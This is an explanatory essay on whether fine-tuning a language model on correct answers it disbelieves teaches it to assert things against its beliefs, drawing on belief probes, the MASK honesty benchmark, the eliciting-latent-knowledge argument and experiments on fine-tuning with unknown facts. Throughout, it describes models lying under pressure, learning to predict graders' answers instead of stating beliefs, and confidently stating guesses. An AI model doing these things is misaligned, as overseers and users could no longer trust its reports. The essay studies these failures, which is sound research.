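# Does training a model on correct answers it disbelieves teach it to assert things against its beliefs?

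## Beliefs, assertions and labels

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which developers adjust its parameters on an enormous body of text so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Developers then usually train the model further through supervised fine-tuning, which uses a smaller collection of prompts, each paired with the answer they want, called the label. The answer key is the process that supplies the labels, whether human experts, a reference dataset or another model. Many labels state facts, and some of those facts contradict what the model would have answered. Training on these labels might correct the model's beliefs, but it might also teach the model to give the answer key's answers regardless of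 what it believes.

Suppose a small model, asked ten times for the capital of Australia, answers Sydney nine times and Melbourne once. Its fine-tuning set contains the same question with the correct label, Canberra. A few passes of training will almost certainly get the model to answer Canberra, but it is much less clear what the model will have learned about Australia or about answering questions.

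### The loss

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe pre-training as a series of slight adjustments, each of which would make the actual next token more probable if the model met the same passage again. Supervised fine-tuning does the same thing to the label. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label:

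loss = −log₂ P(label | prompt)

If the label has several tokens, P is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the loss is a sum over tokens. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.90 and Canberra 0.05. The loss on the label "Canberra" is then 4.3 bits, and it falls to 0.3 bits once training has raised Canberra's probability to 0.80. A label that the model already gives a probability of 0.95 has a loss of only 0.07 bits, so the Canberra label initially adds as much loss as nearly sixty of those. Examples where the model's answer differs from the answer key therefore have a large influence on training, at least early on.

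The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the label. A model that knows nothing about Australia and spreads its probability evenly over twenty cities also gives Canberra 0.05 and has a loss of 4.3 bits. The loss is the same for a model trained on a false label it finds equally improbable. Any parameter change that raises Canberra's probability to 0.80 reduces the loss by the same amount, whether it changes what the model believes about Australia or how it tends to answer questions.

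### How researchers measure a belief

Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers use proxies. A usable definition of a model's belief is the answer it gives steadily when asked neutrally and with no incentive to say otherwise, although the "steadily" condition is a problem.

The easiest proxy for a model's belief is how often it repeats an answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper on the SimpleQA benchmark of factual questions, reports a test in which a model answers the same question 100 times and the share of the most frequent answer is taken as a measure of confidence. Accuracy rose with that share in all the models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, were stricter. They drew fifteen random samples per question, plus one answer generated by always taking the most probable token, and counted an error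 as "self-consistent" only if all sixteen answers meant the same thing. A model that answers Sydney with probability 0.9 on each draw has only about a 21% chance of doing so fifteen times in a row. The results also depend on temperature, the setting that governs how random the sampling is. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which favours the leading answer, whereas the SimpleQA test used 1, so the same model could look consistent in one study and inconsistent in the other.

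Asking the same question repeatedly cannot distinguish a belief from a verbal habit, so some tests also vary the question. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked each model the same neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no questions, added two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the first. If the answers conflicted, they recorded the model as having no belief. Larger models passed these checks more often. The Sydney model would pass the three repeats about 73% of the time, but it would also have to answer the related questions as if Sydney were the capital.

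In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) calculate the strength of a belief from the model's answer probabilities, without sampling. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every way of agreeing, and divide by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. A model that puts 0.60 on "yes", 0.20 on "no" and the rest on evasive answers believes p to degree 0.75.

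All of these depend on the model's output. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to read out what the model represents, such as whether a statement is true.

Estimates of a model's knowledge can differ depending on whether they come from its internal states or its outputs, and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) set out to measure the difference. For each question, the study formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. It compared scores from output probabilities with scores from a probe of the model's internal states, on about 1,700 questions and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe in every model, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama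 to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. In such a case, the correct label would seem to contradict the model's belief if we judged by sampling, but only what the model says if we judged by the probe.

A model's consistent answers can also be poor evidence of what it represents about any particular case. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions to verify, half of them invalid, and it answered YES every time. A probe told valid from invalid with an AUC of 0.96, which is the chance that it ranks a random valid case above a random invalid one. The gap between the model's own probabilities for YES and NO already ranked the cases with an AUC of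 0.89, but a strong general lean towards YES mostly kept that ranking from showing in the answers. Correcting the lean with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Negating the question should have reversed every answer, but the model still mostly said YES. The 1,200 identical answers therefore reflected a bias in answering, and they don't show that the model was hiding what it knew.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Asking a model "neutrally" also needs care. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) recorded models' neutral answers, asked again under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the apparent lies. The review changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a role-play prompt may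 change what the model believes while the role lasts, in which case a mismatch between two contexts does not prove a lie.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers would say that none of this measures belief. Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream is not. The standard for a pre-trained model's internal states is instead how well they help predict the training text, and even an accurate representation of the world would only be a means to that. On this argument, a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning for truthfulness can change this, because it selects internal states for their contribution to true answers. But they acknowledge that human feedback may connect the model only to what the raters believe is true,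 which is close to the worry about answer keys.

Herrmann and Levinstein resist the argument that a model cannot believe anything because it only predicts sequences. That argument infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded reproductive success, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time. Whether a given model also does so is therefore an empirical question. They propose to judge a candidate internal representation of belief by its accuracy, its coherence, its uniformity across subjects, and whether the model uses it in producing output. Models may still lack beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) includes among its open problems the instability of models' outputs, which is hard to reconcile with stable beliefs, and the possibility that their rich internal representations do not drive behaviour in the way beliefs do.

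Under interpretationism, a more permissive view, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its responses to a case and used it to predict the others. These predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The cases required judgement under uncertainty rather than recall of facts, so the results only indirectly support attributing beliefs about capitals to models. They do suggest caution with small models,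 where a steady answer to one wording may predict little about the answer to another.

I think most people in this debate could agree that an operational definition is enough for the question about labels, because that question concerns a relation between observable things.

An observer can record what a model answers before training, what it answers afterwards, and how it then acts in another task where the same fact matters. If these are inconsistent, people who rely on the model's answers have a problem under any theory of belief.

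### Honesty and truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting what it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but untruthful. It would be truthful but dishonest if it said Canberra without changing its belief. Labelling Canberra as correct rewards the truthful answer and, while the model still believes the capital is Sydney, penalises the honest one.

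Whether the dishonest answer "Canberra" would be a lie depends on the definition. *Truthful AI* defines a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, so a true answer cannot be one. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Whether the statement is actually true is irrelevant. Their definition fits the Canberra case better, although intent is hard to establish when fine-tuning has trained the model to give that answer.

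Leaving truth out of the definition also lets MASK separate honesty from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples combines a proposition whose truth is known, neutral questions that bring out the model's belief, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate that belief, such as a job in public relations. MASK measures honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A test that only marks answers right or wrong would have missed the decline in honesty.

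The decline was not inevitable. The top models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private part of the benchmark, avoid lying in about 96% of cases, whereas the models in the original paper lied in between 27% and 63% of cases. However, the leaderboard score also credits evasive answers and cases in which the model has no clear belief, which together make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model believes to be true.

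### Disbelieved and unknown labels

Many researchers use "honesty" more broadly. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) find that the usual definitions require a model to recognise what it knows and does not know, and to express its knowledge faithfully. To train a model for the first requirement, researchers need a way to decide what it knows. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sample several answers to each question (ten in their illustration) and count the question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. They train the model to say that it cannot answer the rest.

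That rule is sensible for their purpose, but it treats two cases alike that differ in a way that matters here. The Sydney model gets none of its ten answers right, and neither does a model that guesses ten different wrong cities. For the Sydney model, Canberra is a disbelieved label because it contradicts an answer the model holds steadily. For the guessing model, Canberra is an unknown label, a correct answer to a question on which the model has no steady view, so it contradicts no belief.

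Tan and colleagues give some reason to think that the difference is real and will last. They counted errors on two sets of factual questions across nine models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors were also harder to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a probe's AUC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.92 when the errors varied and 0.79 when they were self-consistent. One would expect this if the model represents its self-consistent errors much as it represents its correct answers, though the experiment does not establish why these errors arise. If the pattern holds, a training set will contain fewer unknown labels for larger models, but the number of disbelieved labels will not fall as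 much.

Where the model does have a steady view, a label can be true or false, and the model can believe or disbelieve it:

| | The model believes the label | The model disbelieves the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The label is true** | The model says Canberra and the label is Canberra. Training reinforces an answer that is both honest and truthful. | **The model says Sydney and the label is Canberra. This is the case in question.** |
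| **The label is false** | The model says Sydney and the label is Sydney. Training reinforces an honest mistake. | The model says Canberra and the label is Sydney. Training rewards a falsehood that contradicts the model's belief. |

Experiments on false, disbelieved labels are easier to set up than experiments on true, disbelieved ones, since a researcher needs only a question about which the model has a correct belief and a wrong answer to use as the label. They bear on the true case because the label contradicts the model's belief in both. But a true label, unlike a false one, fits the rest of the model's training data about the world, so the model might come to believe it more easily.

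### What training can change

Fine-tuning a model to answer "Canberra" can lower the loss in three ways. First, the model may revise its belief and use Canberra instead of Sydney wherever the capital of Australia matters, in which case saying Canberra is honest. Second, it may store an isolated answer that it gives only to the trained question and perhaps close paraphrases, while everything else it represents about Australia stays the same. Such a model has two inconsistent answers, and MASK's related questions might well lead to a verdict of "no belief".

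The remaining possibility is that training changes the model's reporting rule, which turns what the model represents internally into what it says. The model might move from something like "state my belief" towards "predict the answer key". It could then still believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, and its answers on many other subjects would also be affected, because a reporting rule applies to every question.

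Related questions show whether training has revised a model's belief or only taught it an isolated answer. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia might be trained to answer "Canberra". Related questions would include which city the Australian parliament sits in and where a newly appointed ambassador to Australia should look for a house. The model will answer Canberra to these if its belief has changed, and Sydney if it has learned only an isolated answer. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes the general test, in which a change to one belief should carry over to the beliefs it entails and leave unrelated ones alone.

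This will not catch a changed reporting rule, because a model that predicts the answer key can work out that a key with Canberra as the capital would also put the parliament there. Neutral questioning, the usual way of measuring belief, also fails, because the model may keep predicting the key even when nobody is pressing it. Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure does not work for models able to answer contrary to what they believe. Detecting the change requires other evidence, such as a probe that still indicates Sydney is the capital while the model says Canberra, or a task unlike question-answering in which the model acts as if Sydney were the capital. Researchers can also ask the model whether it lied. When Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure, its admissions and denials of having lied matched their own verdicts in 84%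 of cases.

An isolated answer could produce some of the same signs as a new reporting rule, because the model's original answer, Sydney, also survives alongside the trained reply. Questions unrelated to Australia can distinguish the two, provided that they were never in the training set, the model answered them consistently before training, and it can predict that the answer key would give a different answer. A model that learned only an isolated answer will keep its earlier replies to these questions, while one that learned to predict the key will switch to the key's answers, even where the key is predictably wrong and the model had been right.

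## Why a disbelieved label could teach a model to predict the answer key

A model that states its beliefs has a high loss wherever the answer key differs from them. Training lowers the loss, so with enough disagreements it should favour predicting the answer key instead. Alignment researchers have discussed versions of this argument for many years, mostly about mistaken labels. It also applies to correct labels that the model disbelieves, but some of its premises are then harder to satisfy.

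### The likelihood argument

Two models could have the same beliefs but differ in how they answer questions, with one stating what it believes and the other predicting the answer key. They would have about the same loss on questions where the key matches their beliefs. Where the key contradicts their beliefs, the belief-stating model would give the label a low probability and the key-predicting model would give it a high one. The key-predicting model would therefore fit the data better, and its advantage would grow with each such question.

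Networks learn some rules more easily than others, a tendency called inductive bias, so a better fit does not guarantee that training will produce the key-predicting model. Suppose the bias favours stating beliefs. That advantage has a fixed size, while the key-predicting model's lead in fit grows with the number of labels that contradict the model's beliefs. If developers keep adding data and the share of such labels stays constant, the lead will eventually exceed the advantage.

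Inductive bias might also favour predicting the answer key. To state its beliefs, a model must translate its internal representation of the world into words, and the rules for doing so could take a lot of information to specify. A model that has learned a lot about people already represents how they answer questions, so it may be able to reuse that knowledge to predict the key. In that case, the model might learn to predict the key even if it believed every label.

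### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the argument with a thought experiment. An AI controls a vault full of sensors and machinery and has to keep a diamond safe. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. If the forecast shows a diamond only because a robber will have tampered with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to get the forecast right. The developers want to be able to ask about such things, so they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation, and train it on questions that humans have answered.

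For simplicity, Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Training might then produce a "direct translator", which works out the human's variables from the predictor's. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. Or training might produce a "human simulator", which uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. When a robber has fooled the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

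If the humans answer every training question correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator have identical loss. Christiano and colleagues consider it "not obvious which one gradient descent would find" (gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss). If the humans make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example in which developers show a model a long list of answers marked right or wrong, with one of them marked incorrectly. "Tell the truth" fails on that answer, while "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" fits the whole list.

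Simplicity does not reliably favour the direct translator either. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells, but the humans see only coarse counts and think in terms of objects that move and collide. A direct translator must contain the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator only has to encode how the objects behave, which takes less information once the objects are large. This worry seems weaker for questions about capital cities. A language model learned most of its geography from text, so translating what it represents into the word "Sydney" is probably simple.

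In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues explain that the direct translator can match the human simulator's loss only if the labels contain no systematic errors. They still consider errors a less fundamental obstacle than inductive bias, because training that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also favour it if errors were rare enough. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so their thought experiment shows that a model could learn to simulate its labellers, but not how often this would happen.

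### When the label is correct

In the vault example the model is right and the label is wrong, while the reverse is true when a model disbelieves a correct answer. This difference doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on the probability the model gives the label. If a model that represents the theft gives "the diamond is safe" the same low probability that the Sydney model gives "Canberra", learning to predict the label would reduce the loss by the same amount for both.

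The remedies do depend on whether the label is true. Developers can reduce the number of mistaken labels by checking them more carefully. But an answer key with no mistakes will still contradict the model wherever the model is confidently wrong. If the model is confidently wrong on 3% of questions, a perfect set of 10,000 labels will contradict it 300 times. That 3% is far above the error rate that would be tolerable in the example above. Hiring better labellers could even increase the number of disagreements, since experts will correct misconceptions that ordinary labellers share with the model.

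Christiano and colleagues first propose to avoid penalising honest answers. Developers would generate an alternative to the model's answer and penalise the model only if a human judged its answer unambiguously worse, rather than train it to match a human's answer exactly. A labeller who suspects that the footage is unreliable would not judge an honest report of the theft unambiguously worse, so the model would not be penalised for it. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong, which should make the labeller's confident mistakes rarer. They acknowledge that probabilistic answers are difficult to judge this way. If the diamond turns out to be safe, it is hard to say that a 10% forecast of safety was unambiguously worse than a 90% one.

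None of this protects the model that believes Sydney is the capital. The labeller is rightly confident that Canberra is the better answer, so training still penalises the model for answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues also consider searching for the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour in confusing situations, then either relabelling them more carefully or discarding them. Here, relabelling would produce "Canberra" again, and discarding the example would remove the correction along with the penalty on honesty. A developer who followed the advice strictly would train only on labels that the model does not disbelieve, and would have to find another way to teach it the facts.

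### A rough count

It is possible to put illustrative numbers on the argument. Suppose that predicting the answer key would raise the Sydney model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.05 to 0.80, which saves 4 bits. Suppose also that the key-predicting rule takes 1,000 bits to specify, over and above what the model already has. The rule is worth its cost when

disagreements × bits saved per disagreement > bits needed for the rule

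so it breaks even at 1,000 / 4 = 250 disagreements. With the 300 disagreements in the earlier example, predicting the key comes out 200 bits ahead.

These "bits needed for the rule" come from an idealised picture in which a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and each bit of better fit doubles the odds in its favour. Neural networks do not write out rules and compare their lengths. There is a rough equivalent for fine-tuning, though, if training behaves as though it penalised the squared distance between the new parameters θ and the starting parameters θ₀. That is the same as having a normal prior centred on θ₀. If its standard deviation is σ, the cost of moving to θ is

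‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

On this view, what matters is how far the parameters have to move for the model to start predicting the key.

The change from stating beliefs to predicting the answer key could be quite small, because pre-training has already taught the model to predict what many different people would write. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a language model that answers a question about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck", but would hypothetically call this a superstition if someone asked whether it was true. If the change required only 100 bits, 25 disagreements would be enough.

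On the other hand, the count leaves out the questions on which the model and the key agree. A model is presumably a little less sure of the key's answer than of its own. Suppose it gives the label on these questions a probability of 0.95 when it states its belief and 0.90 when it predicts the key. The difference is only about 0.08 bits per question, but most training questions are of this kind. With 10,000 examples, the break-even point rises from 250 disagreements to about 440.

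I would not rely on any of these figures. They show that the conclusion is sensitive to quantities that are hard to estimate, and that a few hundred disagreements could plausibly be plenty or far too few.

### Where the argument can fail

Predicting the answer key helps a model only if it can tell what the key contains. Labellers' random errors give the model no advantage because it can't predict them, which is why the appendix on data errors is about systematic ones. If the model can predict the label in only one out of ten disagreements, the break-even point in the simple count rises from 250 to 2,500.

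This condition is much harder to meet when the labels are correct. A model that represents the theft, and knows that labellers see only the footage, can easily predict their mistake. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia would have more trouble predicting that the key has Canberra, because if it knew that geographers say Canberra, it would normally take their word for it and stop believing Sydney. A correct label can be both disbelieved and foreseeable if the model knows what the experts think and also thinks they are wrong. For example, a model might have read many enthusiastic reports about a drug and believe it works, while knowing that medical boards reject it. If the boards are right, predicting their answer lowers the model's loss without changing its belief. Something similar could happen with contested history or with institutions the model distrusts, but it seems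 unlikely for most plain facts.

A weaker kind of foresight might apply to plain facts. If the training set contains many countries whose capital is not their largest city, the model could learn that the answer in the key is often a smaller city than the one it would have chosen. That might raise the probability of "Canberra" from 0.05 to 0.20 and reduce the loss by 2 bits, even if the model has no view about why the key follows this pattern.

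Each step of training can also revise the model's beliefs, which the likelihood argument holds fixed. Once the model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, stating that belief gives low loss, and predicting the key instead gives no further benefit. If training revises 240 of the 300 mistaken beliefs, predicting the key saves only 240 bits across the remaining 60 disagreements, well short of the 1,000 bits that the new rule requires.

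Whether revising beliefs takes fewer bits than changing the rule depends on how many separate mistakes there are. Suppose each revision requires 3 bits. Revising 250 beliefs then takes 750 bits, less than the new rule, while revising 500 takes 1,500 bits, more than the new rule. A large number of unrelated corrections therefore favours the new rule, provided the model can predict them. Corrections with a common source favour revision, because a model that has learned from an outdated atlas might fix many errors at once. Correct labels also have an advantage over false ones, since other facts the model has learned may already support them. For example, the Sydney model's training data may well have included the fact that the Australian parliament sits in Canberra.

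Finally, gradient descent makes small changes to the current model, each of which strengthens computations that make the label more probable. This is different from comparing complete rules and selecting the one with the best likelihood. Fine-tuning also often stops after a few passes through the data, long before the model reaches the best possible fit. A model that already states its beliefs, and agrees with most of the labels, might therefore keep stating its beliefs and store the disagreements as individual exceptions. Some critics conclude that labels that are usually right may be enough to train an honest model. They could be right, but if the fit to the data doesn't determine which rule a model learns, even labels that match all of the model's beliefs don't guarantee honesty.

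### Imitating a better-informed author

Labels can also teach a model to assert things it doesn't believe when it has no steady view on the question. Often the labeler knew the answer and the model doesn't, so a model that learns to imitate the labeler will learn to state guesses confidently.

Let h stand for a fact that the author knows and the model does not, and x for the answer. The model minimises its loss on the author's answers by giving each answer the probability

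P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability the model gives to each version h of the fact, and P(x | h) is the probability that an author who knew h would write x. The sum is called marginalising over h. Drawing an answer from P(x) is the same as picking a version of the fact at random, in proportion to its probability, and then writing what an author who knew it would write.

Suppose a model imitates an expert who knows when two countries signed a treaty. The model gives 40% to 1848, 35% to 1851 and 25% to 1853. The expert would state the year, so the model will name 1848 in 40% of its answers, 1851 in 35% and 1853 in 25%, each time with the expert's confidence. If its probabilities are well calibrated, it will be right about 35% of the time overall. It will never write "I'm not sure", because the expert would not write that, whichever year was correct.

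The argument applies to actions as well as answers. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that imitates the expert will rarely use one, even if its own arithmetic is poor. A model that knows more than the person it imitates will look up things it already knows and reproduce that person's mistakes. Developers could in principle solve the problem by putting everything the person knew into the prompt, but they will forget something, and the model will guess at what is missing without saying so.

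This argument should apply to many more labels than the likelihood argument, because it doesn't require the model to predict the answer key. But its conclusion is milder. A model that states as fact a claim it considers only 40% likely is exaggerating its confidence, which is not quite asserting something against its beliefs. As long as the Sydney model gives 90% to Sydney, the formula predicts that imitating an expert will mostly make it say "Sydney" with an expert's confidence, rather than "Canberra". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the answers it produces itself, so it can counteract this overconfidence if admitting uncertainty scores better than a wrong guess.

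Recent models still guess overconfidently. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than the earlier Opus 4.8, though it was more accurate overall. Imitating better-informed authors may be one cause, but these models go through several kinds of training, and any of them might contribute.

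### What the model reads into a label

Training on a label makes that text more probable. But a pre-trained model also has expectations about who writes what, and why. According to one thesis about fine-tuning, training on an example strengthens whatever motive the model attributes to its writer. If so, the same correct label could have different effects depending on what kind of person the model would expect to write it.

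The reasoning is similar to the formula above, but with kinds of speaker in place of missing facts. Suppose the model represents several kinds of speaker, gives each a weight, and mixes their answers. A training step that makes "Canberra" more probable will raise the weight of speakers who were more likely than average to say it and lower the weight of the rest. The table gives invented weights for the Sydney model, chosen so that "Canberra" has its usual probability of 0.05. In the last column, the prompt looks like an exam, which raises the exam candidate's weight from 0.03 to 0.30 and lowers the weight of people who sincerely say Sydney.

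| Kind of speaker | Weight | Chance of saying "Canberra" | Share of Canberra's probability | Share in an exam-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes Sydney and says so | 0.90 | 0.01 | 18% | 4% |
| Expert who knows better | 0.05 | 0.50 | 50% | 16% |
| Exam candidate giving the expected answer | 0.03 | 0.40 | 24% | 77% |
| Liar | 0.02 | 0.20 | 8% | 3% |

With the ordinary prompt, training mostly strengthens the expert, so the model should come to treat Canberra as the capital in other tasks too and stay honest. With the exam-like prompt, training mostly strengthens the candidate. The model should then learn a local version of "predict the answer key", giving expected answers in tests and similar settings while still assuming the capital is Sydney when it helps a diplomat look for a house. If the model instead treats the label as a lie, it should become more willing to deceive people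 about subjects unrelated to Australia. Experiments on other kinds of narrow training fit the general idea. In emergent misalignment, training on one kind of bad output makes a model misbehave widely. In another case, training on outdated bird names made a model answer other questions like someone from the nineteenth century.

A model should usually take a correct label to come from an expert. Most labels in a good dataset match what the model already believes, which suggests that their author is honest and well informed, so the few disagreements look like corrections. A liar would not agree with the model so often, but an exam candidate might. Agreement therefore does little to rule out the exam-candidate reading, which leads the model to predict the answer key. The label's wording could help more. An explanation of how Australia chose Canberra as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne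 sounds like an expert's, whereas the single word "Canberra" could come from almost anyone.

The weakness of the thesis is that a flexible enough story about motives can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would have to establish how a model interprets the training examples before training it on them. One proposal is to examine the pre-trained model's internal activations on the examples for signs that it represents their author as deceptive or playing a part, and to use these signs to predict how its behaviour will change before running the training.

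## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Most experiments on this subject use unknown labels. The model has no steady view that these labels could contradict, so the experiments cannot test the likelihood argument directly, but they do test the argument about imitating a better-informed author. That argument predicts that a model will learn to state guesses as facts. Several researchers had suggested this as a source of hallucinations (confident factual statements that are false or made up). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and many later studies build on their design.

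### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pre-trained. They used EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions with short answers, such as "Where is Paris located?" The model had no documents to consult. The training questions covered twelve relations, such as a person's birthplace or the capital of a region. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model had to answer test questions from what it had learned in pre-training.

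To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and sixteen random samples at a temperature of 0.5. That makes 170 answers per question, which sort the facts into four grades:

| Grade | Greedy answers (10) | Random samples (160) | Share of facts |
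|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model said Belmopan with some prompts and Punta Gorda, the right answer, with others, so that fact is graded MaybeKnown. The Unknown grade was reliable, since none of the models fine-tuned on a single grade or on the natural mix got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

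They then built training sets of 6,142 examples and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all, keeping the mix of relations constant. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it reproduced every label. They also recorded results at the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, which came after five to ten epochs. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. They use test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, because the model gets most questions on Unknown facts wrong whatever the training set.

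### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The model learned Unknown facts far more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set barely changed accuracy. But after 50 epochs, models trained on sets with Unknown facts were less accurate than models trained on the same sets without those facts, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts.

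A simple regression summarises the pattern. Gekhman and colleagues counted how many examples of each kind the model had learned after every epoch, and fitted

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

with accuracy in percentage points. This accounts for 86% of the variation. It predicts 44.2% for a model that has fully learned a set of known facts and 28.6% for one that has fully learned a set of Unknown facts. The actual figure for the second was 25.8%, so the line slightly understates the damage at that extreme. On seven relations that never appeared in training, the coefficients had the same signs but were less than half as large (3.2 and −3.0). Learning where obscure places are located made the model somewhat worse at saying who founded a company.

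They also trained on one grade at a time. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, first for the whole test set and then for the HighlyKnown questions alone.

| Training facts | All questions, best stop | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, best stop | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
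| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

MaybeKnown facts made the best training data. Models trained only on HighlyKnown facts answered 60% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, against 70% for those trained on MaybeKnown facts, perhaps because they got no practice at recalling things they only half knew. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, although it had answered them all correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning.

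Training on MaybeKnown facts may do more harm in other models. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the same grades and trained Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on MaybeKnown facts only. About 21% of Qwen2-7B's HighlyKnown facts dropped to a lower grade, as did 14% of LLaMA3-8B's. Training caused only part of this drop, because some facts change grade when the test is repeated on an unchanged model.

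### Guesses that copy the labels

These results say how many errors a model makes but little about what the errors look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that they resemble the labels on unfamiliar training examples. A model that cannot yet learn the individual answers can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. The best it can do without using the question at all is a "blind guess":

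P_unf = the distribution P(y) that minimises Σ loss(P(y), label), summed over the unfamiliar examples

For supervised fine-tuning, this distribution is the frequency of each label among those examples. If the hypothesis is right, a fine-tuned model should default to the same distribution when users ask it an unfamiliar question.

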